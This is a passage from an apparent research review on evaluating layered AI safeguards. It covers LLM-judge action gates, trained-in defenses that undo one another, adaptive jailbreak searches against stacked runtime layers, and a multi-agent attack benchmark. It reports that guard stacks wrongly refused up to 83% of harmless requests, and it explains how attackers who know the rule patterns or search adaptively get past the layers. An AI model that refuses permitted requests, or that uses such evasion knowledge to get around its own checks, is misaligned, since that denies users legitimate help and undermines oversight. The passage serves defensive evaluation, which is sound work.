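In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) ran such a test on gates that check an AI agent's proposed actions, such as deleting a database, before the agent carries them out. Of the 1,119 labelled actions, drawn from three collections, 560 were dangerous enough to block. One gate was a rule layer of 174 text patterns. The other four were language models acting as judges: GPT-5.5 and three sizes of Claude. Each gate received the text of the action but not the other gates' verdicts, so the results can show shared misses but not interactions.

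The rule layer missed 13.4% of the 560 dangerous actions, and one of the judges missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, 1.4% of the actions would have gotten past both, and 1.3% did (7 actions). Two judges that each missed 10.5% would have both missed 1.1% of the actions if their misses were independent, but they both missed 5.2% (29 actions).

#### Counting equivalent layers

Yang converts these results into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". This is the number of independent layers, all with the same miss rate, that would produce the observed joint miss rate. For a stack of $k$ layers, the common miss rate is the geometric mean of the layers' own rates, $g = (p_1 p_2 \cdots p_k)^{1/k}$. The count $n$ then satisfies $g^n = p_{\text{joint}}$, so

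$$n = \frac{\ln p_{\text{joint}}}{\ln g}$$

For the two judges, $g$ is 10.5% and the joint miss rate is 5.2%. Raising 0.105 to the power 1.31 gives 0.052, so the pair performs like about 1.3 independent layers instead of 2.

The count has a floor, which is needed to interpret it. Under the bound for blocking layers, $p_{\text{joint}}$ cannot exceed the smallest individual miss rate, so $n$ cannot fall below $\ln(\min p_i)/\ln g$. If the layers have equal miss rates, the floor is 1. With miss rates of 5% and 50%, the floor is 1.62, so a pair could seem to be worth more than one and a half layers even though the weaker layer adds nothing.

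| Pair | Median φ | Equivalent layers | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 0.43 | 1.22–1.44 | 1.02–1.17 |
| Rule layer and one judge | 0.01 | 1.86–2.09 | 1.01–1.09 |

Correlations were statistically significant for all six pairs of judges, but for none of the four pairs of a judge and the rule layer. All four judges together were worth only 1.65 layers. Using judges from different companies helped little. Yang later tested a DeepSeek model on two of the collections, and pairing it with each of the other judges was worth 1.26 to 1.34 layers.

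The small correlation between rules and judges does not prove that they fail independently. Before collecting the final data from most of the judges, Yang set limits on how much association would still count as independence, but the results were too uncertain to show that the association fell within them. On another team's collection of risky shell commands, where every gate missed most cases, the rule-and-judge pairs were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence, and the judge pairs were even closer to complete overlap.

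#### Improving a layer without improving the stack

Yang also added a pack of cloud-security patterns to the rule layer, which reduced the layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. But when Yang combined the rule layer with any three of the judges, the pack stopped no additional dangerous actions, because the judges already caught everything it would have added. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of dangerous actions by itself, but it caught two or three that each trio of judges had missed.

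The pack also made the rule layer look less independent. On the collection where the pack had most of its effect, the equivalent-layer count for the rule layer and the GPT-5.5 judge fell from 1.96 to 1.71, although the number of actions both missed stayed at seven. The rule layer had become better at easy cases, so a larger proportion of its remaining misses were ones the judge also missed. An evaluator who saw only the lower equivalent-layer count might wrongly conclude that the pack had weakened the pair.

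*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines the same trade-off in programs. In its model, debugging can make each version of a program more reliable but may also make the versions less diverse. A developer choosing what to improve should therefore look at the cases that the whole stack misses, because one layer's score may improve only on cases that another layer already handles.

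#### How to count an escalation

The gates could also return "review", which passes the action to a person. The table counts this as a miss because the gate did not stop the action itself. If a review counts as a catch, judge pairs are worth 1.21 to 1.57 layers, and rule-and-judge pairs are still worth more, at 1.80 to 2.13.

Yang found five conclusions that depended on whether requests for review counted as catches or misses, and counting them as catches favored GPT-5.5 each time. GPT-5.5 asked for review on 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, far more than any other gate. Its miss rate was 1.4% with reviews counted as catches and 9.8% with reviews counted as misses. It appeared to catch 21 actions that the three Claude judges had all missed, but 8 of those were requests for review. Which rule is right depends on whether a person will be there to stop the action, and Yang had no data on human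 reviewers. An evaluator who doesn't know how reviewers will perform should report results under both rules.

#### What the test leaves open

The rule layer's developers had tuned it on one of the three collections and added missing rules after testing it on another, which gave it an advantage on both. On the third, which covered areas such as cloud credentials and software supply chains, it missed 52.9% of dangerous actions. If two layers fail independently, one that misses half of the attacks can at best halve the other's misses.

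None of the actions came from an attacker adapting to the gates. Someone who knows the 174 patterns can write an action that matches none of them, leaving only the judge to stop it. A count near 2 on a fixed list therefore doesn't show that the gates would stop someone searching for actions that both miss. Fixed tests are useful for finding layers that duplicate each other, but a developer who expects determined attackers also needs to test the full stack against people who adapt their attacks to it.

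Yang estimated how much of the judges' overlap came from difficulty by scoring each action on how many gates outside the pair had missed it. The share ranged from 31.8% to 61.8%, depending on which gates supplied the score and how reviews counted. The remainder might reflect blind spots shared by language models, or difficulty that a handful of other gates could not measure. Yang also checked whether disguised commands explained the overlap, but two judges both missed these less often than they both missed other commands.

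### Cancer drugs that help different patients

Cancer doctors have a similar problem working out why drug combinations succeed. Palmer and Sorger (2017), in *Combination Cancer Therapy Can Confer Benefit via Patient-to-Patient Variability*, argue that many combinations work because different patients respond to different drugs. Under what they call independent drug action, each patient does only as well on the combination as on whichever drug works better for them. The combination can still beat either drug alone across a group of patients, just as two filters can beat either filter alone by catching different attacks.

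In a melanoma trial, 24% of patients responded to ipilimumab and 54% to nivolumab. If the responses were uncorrelated, 65% of patients would respond to at least one drug, even if neither drug made the other more effective. The disease stayed under control for a median of about 3 months with ipilimumab, 7 with nivolumab and more than 12 with both. Palmer and Sorger simulated patients who each received only the benefit of their better drug. The simulated median was 14 months with uncorrelated responses, and a weak correlation of about 0.25 fit the trial best.

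They estimated typical correlations from experiments in which researchers implanted pieces of the same human tumor in several mice and gave the mice different drugs. The average correlation was 0.37, rising to 0.51 for drugs with related targets. Yang's gates show a similar pattern, with more overlap between two language models than between a language model and a list of rules. AI evaluators can measure this overlap much more easily than doctors can, because they can test every filter on the same attack.

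Independent action matched the results of most combinations that Palmer and Sorger examined in human trials, but about a third did better than it predicted. For example, adding bevacizumab to chemotherapy for ovarian or colorectal cancer delayed the disease about two months longer than expected. This fits other evidence that bevacizumab makes chemotherapy more effective by changing the tumor's blood vessels, which would be an interaction between the drugs. Such cases seem uncommon, and *Lessons learned from 20 years of preclinical testing in pediatric cancers* describes clinically successful combinations with well-documented synergy as rare.

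The benefit of two chances can also hide antagonism. In one of Palmer and Sorger's simulations, the drugs interfered with each other, so each acted as if the patient had received only two thirds of the dose. The combination still outperformed either drug alone across the population because responses to the two drugs were uncorrelated. An AI stack could likewise have a lower breach rate than any of its layers alone even if one layer weakened another.

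### Telling overlap from interaction

For layers that only block, an evaluator can tell overlap from interaction by running each layer separately on the same saved text and recording whether it blocks each case. If the layers do not interact, the assembled stack should miss exactly the cases that every layer missed on its own. This prediction already accounts for overlap, so it does not require independence or any of the usual baselines.

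The two filters in the example share 36 misses. If the assembled stack misses 45 attacks, at least nine of those are attacks that one of the filters stopped when it ran alone. That is an interaction, even though the stack still misses fewer attacks than either filter alone, which misses 60. Without the case-by-case record, the evaluator could calculate a $\varphi$ of 0.69 from the 15% joint miss rate and mistake the interaction for a strong correlation.

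A few changed verdicts may only be noise, especially if the layers are language models. When Yang had the Claude judges assess actions one at a time instead of in batches of ten, they changed more than one verdict in ten. The evaluator should therefore run both the separate layers and the assembled stack more than once under the same conditions, and check whether verdicts differ more between the two setups than between repeats of the same setup.

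This method does not work for layers that rewrite prompts or change the model's weights, because testing each layer separately does not show how it handles the text it would receive in the full stack. For those layers, the evaluator has to measure all four combinations: neither layer, each one alone, and both together.

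## Can one trained-in defense undo another?

Training a second defense into a model can undo part of the first, because both change the same weights. In *Defenses at Odds*, Meng and colleagues tested this by applying pairs of defenses in sequence to six open models with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters. In 57 of 144 sequences, the second defense reduced the risk it targeted, but the risk the first had reduced rose again.

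Not all 57 are interactions. A second defense may raise the first risk through a side effect that it would also have caused in a model with no other defense.

### How much of the first defense survives

The six defenses cover three risks. The two safety defenses are DPO, described earlier, and CAT, which disturbs a model's internal representation of the prompt during training and teaches the model to stay safe anyway. The two privacy defenses make a model forget chosen text. They are RMU, also described earlier, and NPO, which makes the model less likely to produce that text. For fairness, Unbias unlearns stereotyped associations, while task-vector editing measures how the weights change when a copy of the model becomes more biased and subtracts that change. Before applying any defense, the researchers taught every model facts about fictitious authors so that the privacy defenses had something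 to remove.

They paired only defenses that target different risks, which gives 24 ordered pairs per model. To measure what the second defense undoes, they use the Relative Regression Rate. If $S_0$ is the score for the first risk with no defense, $S_1$ the score after the first defense, and $S_2$ the score after both, then

$$\text{RRR} = \frac{S_2 - S_1}{S_0 - S_1}$$

An RRR of 0.3 means the second defense undid 30% of the risk reduction the first achieved. At 1, the first risk is back at its original level. A negative value means the second defense reduced the first risk further.

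Fairness defenses were the most fragile. Their protection regressed in 30 of the 48 sequences that began with one, compared with 18 of 48 for safety defenses and 9 of 48 for privacy defenses. Many of the losses were small, with the second defense undoing less than a tenth of the first one's gain in 26 of the 57 conflicts. Applying CAT after a fairness defense caused the most consistent losses, undoing 19% to 72% of the gain in each of the 12 cases (two fairness defenses on six models).

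The effects of most other pairs varied by model. Applying NPO after DPO undid 23% of DPO's safety gain on the small Llama model and 70% on the small Gemma model, but it lowered the breach rate further on the larger Llama and Gemma models. NPO's effect also depended on which defense came first. On the small Llama model, it raised the breach rate when applied after DPO but lowered it when applied after CAT.

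Meng and colleagues trained each sequence only once. They averaged safety scores over three sets of generated answers, which reduces the randomness in a finished model's responses, but a second training run might produce a model that behaves differently. They therefore present the 57 conflicts as a description of these runs, not an estimate of how often the same pairs would conflict if training were repeated. A pattern that recurs in 12 out of 12 cases is harder to attribute to an unlucky run than a single result for one pair on one model.

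### Separating interactions from side effects

The RRR only describes what the second defense does to a model that already has the first. To find an interaction, an evaluator also needs to know what the second defense does to the same risk alone, which is the missing cell of the four-cell table. Meng and colleagues don't make this comparison, but the risk scores they publish allow it. For DPO and NPO on the small Llama model, the scores are:

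| Defenses applied | Breach rate | Privacy risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.35% | 0.704 |
| DPO only | 46.70% | 0.701 |
| NPO only | 54.21% | 0.075 |
| DPO, then NPO | 50.95% | 0.056 |
| NPO, then DPO | 25.91% | 0.073 |

The privacy score, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how much of the text to be forgotten the model can still predict.

NPO and DPO still interact. NPO lowers the breach rate by about 11 percentage points when used alone, but raises it by about 4 when applied after DPO, a difference of 15 points in the harmful direction. The result is also a reversal, because the pair does worse than DPO alone. With 404 test prompts, sampling error could explain the 4-point rise, and therefore the reversal, but probably not the whole 15-point interaction.

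In the other order, with NPO first and DPO second, the same two defenses reinforce each other. They leave a breach rate of 26%, compared with about 36% if their effects added and the 39% that Bliss independence predicts. A developer with this model should apply NPO first, since that halves the breach rate while only slightly raising the privacy risk. On the larger Llama model, the opposite order was better. DPO followed by NPO left a breach rate of 41% and a privacy risk of 0.03, while NPO followed by DPO left 67% and 0.25.

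The RRR can mislead, as the results for the small Gemma model show. Applying NPO after DPO raised the breach rate from 41% to 52%, which undid 70% of DPO's gain and was one of the largest regressions in the study. But NPO alone raised the rate from 57% to 81%, so it did less damage after DPO than on the undefended model, whether measured in percentage points, ratios or odds. The regression is NPO's ordinary side effect, which DPO seems to have reduced.

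The same comparison is possible for all 57 conflicts. In 8 of them, the second defense raised the first risk by no more than it did when applied alone, so a side effect is enough to explain the regression. In the other 49, it raised the risk by more. In 36 of those 49, the second defense lowered the first risk when applied alone but raised it once the first defense was in place. These are crossovers, so neither the choice of scale nor overlap between the defenses can explain them. Some are tiny, though, and an evaluator should not read much into those because each sequence was run only once.

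#### When the first defense blocks the second

The RRR also misses cases in which the first defense stops the second from working. On the larger Qwen model, NPO alone cut the privacy risk from 0.84 to 0.03. Applied after DPO, it left the risk almost unchanged at 0.82. The RRR for this sequence is slightly negative because the breach rate fell a little, so the sequence doesn't count as a conflict even though the privacy defense failed.

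RMU failed almost as badly on the same DPO-trained model, which makes a single bad run a less likely explanation. Both fairness defenses worked on that model. Applying NPO first and DPO second left the privacy risk at 0.03. To catch this kind of failure, an evaluator has to compare the second defense's gain when added to the first with its gain when used alone.

### What single defenses do to other risks

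Side effects are common enough that an evaluator should expect them. *One Risk Down, Another Up* (Meng, Cong and colleagues, 2025), by an overlapping team, compared 32 defended models with their undefended originals. The team made 18 of the defended models by applying six defenses to three base models, and took the other 14 from other researchers' public releases. They scored each model on risks that its defense did not target, using nine measures of safety, fairness and privacy.

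The untargeted risk changed by a statistically significant amount in 128 of 166 comparisons (77.1%), rising in 83 and falling in 45. Meng, Cong and colleagues call these changes "cross-risk interactions", but they are side effects of a single defense, since each model has only one defense under test. Aalto University's *Deployment Concerns for ML Systems* (2026), a summary of research on this subject, lists conflicts between defenses separately from side effects on unrelated risks.

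The significance tests also don't show that training a defense again would produce the same result. Each test compares five sets of answers from one defended model with five from its original, so it shows only that those two models differ. If no defense had changed anything, about 8 of the 166 comparisons would look significant by chance at the 5% threshold, far fewer than 128.

#### Weak tests can hide a side effect

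Some of the side effects appeared only under stronger tests. A public version of Mistral that had gone through safe unlearning, which makes a model forget harmful answers, refused direct requests for private information as often as the original did, but leaked 60% more under an attack designed to extract email addresses from the training data. On the small Llama model, safe unlearning improved the score for direct requests by 31% but made extraction 13% more successful. An evaluator who asked the Llama model only direct questions would have concluded that the defense improved privacy.

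#### Is it the defense or just more training?

Any further training might change a model's behavior, even if it isn't meant as a defense. To check this, Meng, Cong and colleagues took four cases in which a defense had raised a risk it didn't target. They trained the same base models on grade-school math problems instead, matching the learning rate, batch size and number of steps.

In two of the four cases, math training lowered the risk, whereas the defense raised it. For example, NPO increased misuse of the small Llama model by 35%, while math training reduced it by 6%. In the other two, math training raised the risk, but by much less than the defense did (10% compared with 36%, and 20% compared with 56%). General effects of training therefore seem to explain part of the increase in some cases, but not all of it. The researchers checked only these four selected cases, so the same may not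 hold for the rest.

#### Side effects may not carry over between studies

The two studies suggest that it is risky to fill in the missing cell of a four-cell table with a side effect measured in someone else's experiment. Both applied NPO to the same small Llama and Gemma models. In *One Risk Down, Another Up*, NPO made the Llama model comply with more harmful requests and the Gemma model with fewer. In *Defenses at Odds*, it made the Llama model comply with fewer and the Gemma model with more. The studies used different prompts and graded the answers differently, and only *Defenses at Odds* reports first teaching the models about fictitious authors. Any of these differences could explain the conflicting results, so all four cells should come from the same experiment.

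### Changes inside the model

In *Defenses at Odds*, Meng and colleagues examined 11 sequences of defenses more closely to find out why a later defense undoes an earlier one. They assumed that a risk corresponds to a direction in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. For safety, they found the direction by subtracting the average activations for harmless requests from those for harmful ones. They kept the direction only if pushing the activations along it made the model more inclined to comply than to refuse.

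Next they checked whether the first defense depended on this direction. They ran the defended model with its activations along the direction reset to their pre-defense values. If the risk rose, the defense had been relying at least partly on changing those activations.

Finally, they measured whether the second defense pushed the activations back. For each input and layer, let $a$ be the first defense's shift along the direction and $b$ the second defense's shift. Adding up over inputs and layers gives a score they call representational directional compatibility:

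$$\text{RDC} = \frac{\sum a\,b}{\sum a^2}$$

If the second defense exactly cancels the first defense's shift, the score is −1. A positive score means that both push the same way.

The score was negative in all eight sequences where the earlier protection regressed and positive in all three where it did not. On the small Llama model, applying RMU after DPO undid 31% of DPO's gain and scored −1.69, while the reverse order undid nothing and scored 0.39. The size of the score is much less informative about how much protection was lost. NPO after DPO scored −1.79 on the small Llama model and only −0.05 on the small Gemma model, but it undid far more of DPO's gain on Gemma.

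This is decent evidence that later training can reverse the internal changes that an earlier defense relies on, although the researchers selected the 11 cases and don't claim that every conflict works this way. It doesn't separate interactions from side effects, because a defense that always pushes a model toward compliance would get a negative score after DPO even if DPO didn't change the size of that push. The Gemma case also has a negative score, although NPO's side effect explains the whole regression. Measuring the second defense's shift in an undefended model as well would help distinguish interactions from side effects.

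#### A repair for six conflicts

The researchers used this finding to design a repair, Conflict-Triggered Directional Retention (CTDR). It adds a penalty to the second defense's training objective:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{2} + \lambda \sum_{\ell} w_\ell\, \frac{\sum_x \max(0,\,-a_\ell(x)\,b_\ell(x))^2}{\sum_x a_\ell(x)^2}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_2$ is the second defense's usual objective, $\ell$ runs over the layers that support the first defense, and $w_\ell$ is larger for layers that matter more to the first defense. The penalty is zero when the second defense preserves or adds to the first one's shift, and grows as it reverses that shift. The penalty strength $\lambda$ was the same in all six tests.

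| Model and sequence | Undone without CTDR | Undone with CTDR | Second defense's gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Llama, DPO then RMU | 31% | −5% | 99.5% |
| Small Llama, DPO then NPO | 23% | −43% | 97.8% |
| Small Gemma, DPO then NPO | 70% | 0% | 96.9% |
| Large Gemma, CAT then NPO | 22% | −44% | 100.0% |
| Large Qwen, NPO then CAT | 4.5% | 0% | 100.5% |
| Large Qwen, Unbias then CAT | 53% | −8% | 100.9% |

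Negative percentages mean the first risk fell further. For DPO followed by NPO on the small Llama model, the repaired breach rate works out to about 39%, the rate Bliss independence predicts for two defenses that don't interact.

CTDR also removed the regression on the small Gemma model. That regression was a side effect, but developers will want to prevent both kinds. However, all six sequences come from the group the researchers used to develop the idea. They also didn't compare CTDR with simpler ways of preserving earlier training, so it is unknown whether CTDR works better than those.

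### Any further training can weaken safety

A second defense may erode the first simply because it is more training. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three harmless tasks in a row, trying all six orders. The tasks were writing code, summarizing German text and answering science questions. Both models ended up with higher breach rates than they started with, and much of the variation between orders depended on which task came last.

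This matters for interpreting *Defenses at Odds*, where CAT caused the most consistent losses. CAT's learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, was at least ten times that of any other defense in the study. Heavy retraining of any kind might have erased the fairness defenses just as well. To test this, an evaluator could take a model that already has the first defense, train one copy with the second defense and another on harmless material with the same settings, and compare how much of the first defense each copy loses. The math-training controls in *One Risk Down, Another Up* are similar, but they started from undefended models.

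One common remedy is replay, which mixes examples of safe behavior into the later training. Replay can work in two ways. The first, which Ruellan and Benavides-Prado call exposure, trains the model on supplied refusals to harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones. The second, distillation, penalizes the model for departing from the original model's output probabilities on the same examples. The researchers tested all four combinations (neither method, each alone, and both together) and computed the interaction for both the breach rate and the false refusal rate.

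Compared with the original Mistral model, exposure cut the breach rate by 51 percentage points but raised false refusals by 53 points on harmless requests chosen to look dangerous. Distillation cut the breach rate by 5 points and raised false refusals by 5. Using both led to more breaches than exposure alone, but fewer false refusals. An evaluator who looked only at the breach rate would conclude that distillation weakens exposure, but a developer might still prefer the combination because exposure alone causes so many false refusals.

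Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's design avoids two weaknesses of *Defenses at Odds*. They repeated the four conditions with three random seeds for one order of tasks, and they ran an extra control that matched the batches and number of updates but left out both replay methods. But their two methods act during the same training run and protect against the same risk, so the results don't show what happens when a developer adds a defense against a new risk months later.

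### How order changes the result

Before anyone tested pairs of defenses this way, researchers had found that results can depend strongly on the order in which changes are made to a model. In *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) tested 417 combinations of three kinds of change: editing individual facts, unlearning hazardous knowledge, and compressing a model to make it cheaper to run. Only unlearning is a safety mitigation, but developers compress most models they deploy, so a defense usually has to keep working after compression.

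They proposed two measures. Order-free error is the shortfall from a perfect score in the better of the two orders, and order sensitivity is the difference in score between them. In one test, they edited facts by fine-tuning and used a method called gradient difference to unlearn hazardous material. The edits succeeded 99% of the time in the better order and 32% in the worse one. When they used RMU for the unlearning, the edits succeeded about 99% of the time in both orders. Compression often made unlearning harder, and with RMU, unlearning first and compressing afterwards generally worked better.

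Order-free error has a similar weakness to the RRR. It measures how good the combined result is without comparing it to what each method achieves alone, so a method that works poorly by itself appears to combine poorly with others. Kolbeinsson and colleagues acknowledge this problem for gradient ascent, an older unlearning method that performed badly throughout.

They also found that MMLU, a test of general knowledge, is a poor guide to whether two changes are compatible. For one pair of editing and compression methods, the success rate of the edits differed by 24 percentage points depending on which method was applied first, while MMLU scores barely differed. Both studies of defenses described above use MMLU to check that their models still work. A stable score helps rule out a general collapse, but it doesn't show that the first defense is intact.

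Averages across goals can also hide order effects. *OrthAlign* (2025) presents a training method meant to keep updates for different goals from interfering with each other. Training for harmlessness and then helpfulness gave an average score of 79.6, and the reverse order gave 77.3, which the paper presents as a sign of robustness to order. But each goal scored higher when it was trained last, with helpfulness at 71 instead of 62 and harmlessness at 93 instead of 88.

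The order of training stages can matter partly because an earlier stage can change what a later one learns from. According to *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026), this happens when a model trains on its own outputs, since earlier training changes those outputs. In the paper's experiments, reinforcement learning could make a model more capable but cause later training from a teacher model to make it worse. Those experiments concern capability. Most of the defenses in *Defenses at Odds* train on fixed datasets, so the explanation fits them less well.

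### Predicting conflicts without training

Testing every sequence takes a lot of compute, so it would help to predict which defenses will conflict. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* proposes a method called Def\Con, which requires no training. It first checks whether the two defenses act at the same stage (before, during or after training).

If they do, Def\Con predicts a conflict when the second defense changes the whole model or every training example, because that would override the first. It predicts no conflict when the second defense changes only particular examples or outputs.

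If the defenses act at different stages, Def\Con predicts a conflict when the first deliberately uses a weakness that the second reduces, and otherwise predicts that the pair is compatible. For example, an owner can watermark a model by planting a backdoor, a hidden pattern that triggers a known response and so proves where the model came from. A later defense that removes backdoors would also remove the watermark.

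Def\Con correctly predicted seven of eight results from earlier research, but its designers had used earlier research to refine it. Their test of 30 new combinations on two sets of images is a better check. Def\Con correctly classified all 22 compatible pairs but only 5 of the 8 conflicts, which gives a balanced accuracy (the average of the two success rates) of 81%. A simpler rule, which treats defenses as compatible whenever they act at different stages, scored 36%. After the designers retuned the defenses, one of the three missed conflicts disappeared, which raised Def\Con's score to 86%.

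In all five conflicts that Def\Con caught, a defense against backdoors threatened a watermark made from a backdoor. Def\Con missed a conflict between adversarial training and pruning, which removes some of a model's weights to disable backdoors. On face images, the adversarially trained model classified 37% of manipulated images correctly before pruning and none after. The designers suspect that the two defenses depend on some of the same weights, which Def\Con has no step to detect.

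The designers also left out the ten combinations in which both defenses act during training, as they do in *Defenses at Odds*. Def\Con's rule for such pairs would predict a conflict in all 144 of Meng and colleagues' sequences, because all six of their defenses change the model as a whole, but the first defense became less effective in 57. The rule also makes the same prediction for both orders, so a developer could not have used it to learn that NPO should come before DPO on the small Llama model and after it on the larger one.

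## What happens when separate runtime layers are assembled?

Layers placed around a model can interfere with each other if one changes the text or model behavior that another depends on. They don't share weights, so one cannot overwrite another the way a later round of training can overwrite an earlier one. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested for interference by measuring seven layers one at a time and then attacking them as a working stack. They found more breaches and more false refusals than expected from the separate measurements. The evidence of an interaction is strong for the false refusals but weak for the breaches.

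### Seven layers, measured three ways

Five of the seven layers only block. They are a filter for improbable text, a cruder statistical check for unusual text, a guard model, and two probes, one at an early network layer and one at a middle layer. The other two, the refusal-priming prompt and the perturbation layer that takes a vote over garbled copies of each request, change what the model generates.

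For each defense, an adaptive search looked for prompts that would get 100 harmful requests past it. The search took account of how the defense worked. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran every search three times, which gives 300 attempts per defense, and used the results to measure three things:

- **Shared vulnerable requests:** whether the same harmful requests succeed against two layers when the attacker can write a different prompt for each.
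- **Failure on the same prompt:** whether two layers both let a given prompt through.
- **Breaches of the assembled stack:** how often the attacker beats all the layers working together.

Someone deploying the stack cares about the last of these, and the other two don't determine it. A prompt that gets past one layer may fail against the next, so an attacker who can get past every layer separately may still have no single prompt that gets past all of them.

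The layers seem to be vulnerable to the same requests. Among the fifteen pairs that exclude the guard model, the correlation $\varphi$ ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Two runs of the same search against the model with no layers correlated about as strongly, at 0.62. No pair exceeded that by more than 0.026, which is much less than the spread of 0.094 among the three estimates behind the 0.62. Most of the correlation comes from some requests being easier to get answered than others, since adjusting for difficulty removed 71% of it.

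To test whether layers failed on the same prompts, the researchers ran 800 prompts from the searches through every layer. Failures of the improbable-text filter and the early probe had a correlation of 1, but only because neither layer blocked any prompts. Each layer also had a correlation of 1 with the bare model. An evaluator who left out the bare model could mistake two inactive layers for two that share a blind spot.

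A high block rate can be just as misleading. In a repeat of the test on Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses more readily, the middle probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts. Results with the probe still correlated with the bare model's at 0.965, because almost all the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway.

### More breaches than predicted

Alotaibi and Ahmed predicted how the stack would perform by counting a request as breached only if the separate searches had found a breach for it against every layer. They then attacked the assembled layers directly.

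| Layers | Breach rate when assembled | Predicted from separate runs | Best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six layers, without the guard model | 57% | 47% | 65% |
| Improbable-text filter and statistical check | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Both probes | 75% | 67% | 73% |
| Middle probe and priming prompt | 76% | 67% | 73% |
| Statistical check and perturbation layer | 66% | 59% | 65% |

They left out the guard model because it stopped nearly every attack. All seven layers together had a breach rate of 2%, compared with 3% for the guard model alone, which is too small a difference to show whether the layers interact. The guard model's breach rate also depended on the attack. A different adaptive search, with about a thirtieth of the budget, got past it 19% of the time.

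In every row of the table, the assembled layers let through more than predicted. The gap was 10 percentage points for the six-layer stack (57.3% against a predicted 47.3%) and 6.7 to 8.7 points for the pairs. All five gaps were statistically significant. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute them to interactions that testing layers one at a time cannot reveal.

### Repeated attacks can produce the same gap

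Run-to-run variation in the attack could produce gaps like these even if the layers did not interact. The attack's search involves chance, so it may succeed on a request in one run and fail on the same request in the next. The prediction requires success in several separate runs, while an attack on the assembled stack needs to succeed only once.

The bare model shows how large this effect is. Each run of the search breaches 74% of requests, and two runs correlate at 0.62. By the joint-miss formula, the share that both runs breach is

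$$0.74^2 + 0.62 \times 0.74 \times 0.26 \approx 0.67$$

If an evaluator labelled these two runs "layer A" and "layer B", the predicted breach rate for the stack would be 67% and the measured rate would be 74%. The evaluator would report a 7-point gap between prediction and measurement, even though the two layers don't exist. The gaps for the four real pairs are about the same size.

Eckhardt and Lee's model of redundant programs applies here too, with $\theta$ as the chance that one run breaches a particular request. The share of requests breached in both of two runs is $E[\theta^2]$, which is less than the single-run rate $E[\theta]$ unless every request either always succeeds or always fails.

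The improbable-text filter and the statistical check are the clearest example. On the 800 shared prompts, the filter blocked none and the statistical check blocked seven, so the pair was almost the same as the bare model. Neither layer provided much protection for the other to take away, yet the gap was 7 points.

Chance has a larger effect with six layers because the prediction requires six successes. If $\theta$ follows a beta distribution (a flexible curve for probabilities) that matches the 74% breach rate and the 0.62 correlation, six runs against the bare model would all succeed on about 56% of requests. That is 18 points below the rate for a single run, so a 10-point gap for six real layers does not establish antagonism either. On Llama-2, attacks breached the six-layer stack on 6.3% of requests, compared with a prediction of 1.3%, but chance affects that comparison too. Each run against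 the bare Llama model succeeded on about 15% of requests, and two runs would both succeed on only about 6%.

The significance test shows that the predicted and measured rates probably differ by more than sampling error. It doesn't show that the layers interact, because the prediction would be too low even if they did not. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared the layers' shared vulnerable requests with repeated attacks on the bare model, but did not make the same comparison for the assembled stack.

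The best single layer is a fairer reference because its breach rate also comes from individual runs. All four pairs did worse than their better layer alone, by 0.3 to 2.7 points, which chance could easily explain. The six-layer stack did 7 points better than its best layer alone, a difference of a little under two standard errors if the results are treated as separate samples. The pairs therefore gained nothing measurable from their second layer, but the six layers together probably provided some extra protection.

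Running a separate attack search against each system can also make a layer look harmful. On Llama-2, the search breached 50% of requests with the perturbation layer and 15% without it, but testing both systems on identical prompts removed most of the difference. Prompts found while attacking the perturbation layer breached it 53% of the time and the bare model 42% of the time. For prompts found while attacking the bare model, the rates were 17% and 15%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The original gap arose mostly because the search found stronger prompts when attacking the perturbation layer.

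### Harmless requests that only the full stack refuses

The false refusals are much better evidence of an interaction. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested each layer on 100 harmless requests written as counterparts to the harmful ones. The bare model refused 8, the model with the priming prompt refused 39, and the model with the perturbation layer refused 20.

If the layers had not affected one another, the full stack would have refused only the 60 requests that at least one layer refused by itself. It refused 83, made up of those 60 and another 23 that no layer had refused by itself. On 400 requests from a separate collection for testing whether models are overcautious, the stack refused 99.5%, compared with a predicted 90%.

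Chance cannot easily explain the 23 refusals above the predicted 60. The refusal tests involved no attack search, which was the main source of variation in the breach results. Random refusals would also raise the prediction, because a request counts toward the 60 if any one of seven separate tests refused it. The excess is therefore more convincing than it would be for breaches, where chance makes the predicted rate too low.

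The priming prompt and the perturbation layer together probably cause the extra refusals. A model might answer a slightly garbled request under normal instructions, and a clean request under cautious instructions, but refuse a garbled request under cautious instructions. The guard model isn't necessary for the effect, because the stack without it refused 82 requests, compared with the 56 expected from its layers' separate results.

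Alotaibi and Ahmed also suggest that the probes read activations that the other layers have already altered. That is hard to reconcile with the order they give, in which the probes screen the original prompt before either of those layers acts. They don't report a refusal rate for the priming prompt and perturbation layer together. That measurement would complete a four-cell table and show how much of the excess the pair accounts for.

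An evaluator could miss this interaction by using the wrong baseline. Multiplying the seven layers' answer rates implies a refusal rate of 81%, close to the measured 83%. But this counts the bare model's 8% refusal rate seven times. Counting it once, as Bliss independence requires, lowers the prediction to 68%. The request-by-request record is better than either calculation because it identifies the 23 requests that only the full stack refused.

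Layered systems don't have to be this restrictive. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, selected combinations of layers partly for how well they preserved the quality of ordinary answers. They tested three of these on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with 250 harmless prompts. The combinations refused between 1.2% and 8.0% of the prompts, while the models without these layers refused none. One combination included a layer that modifies the prompt, along with input and output guards, so a layer that changes text doesn't necessarily make a stack unusable.

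### One guardrail stack, two models

A layer's performance can also depend on the model it surrounds. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of five AI agents running a simulated nuclear power plant. An attacker sends the team messages over up to ten turns, and an attack succeeds if the plant loses one of six critical safety functions, such as the ability to remove heat from the core. The simulator detects the loss directly, so the breach rate doesn't depend on an AI grader.

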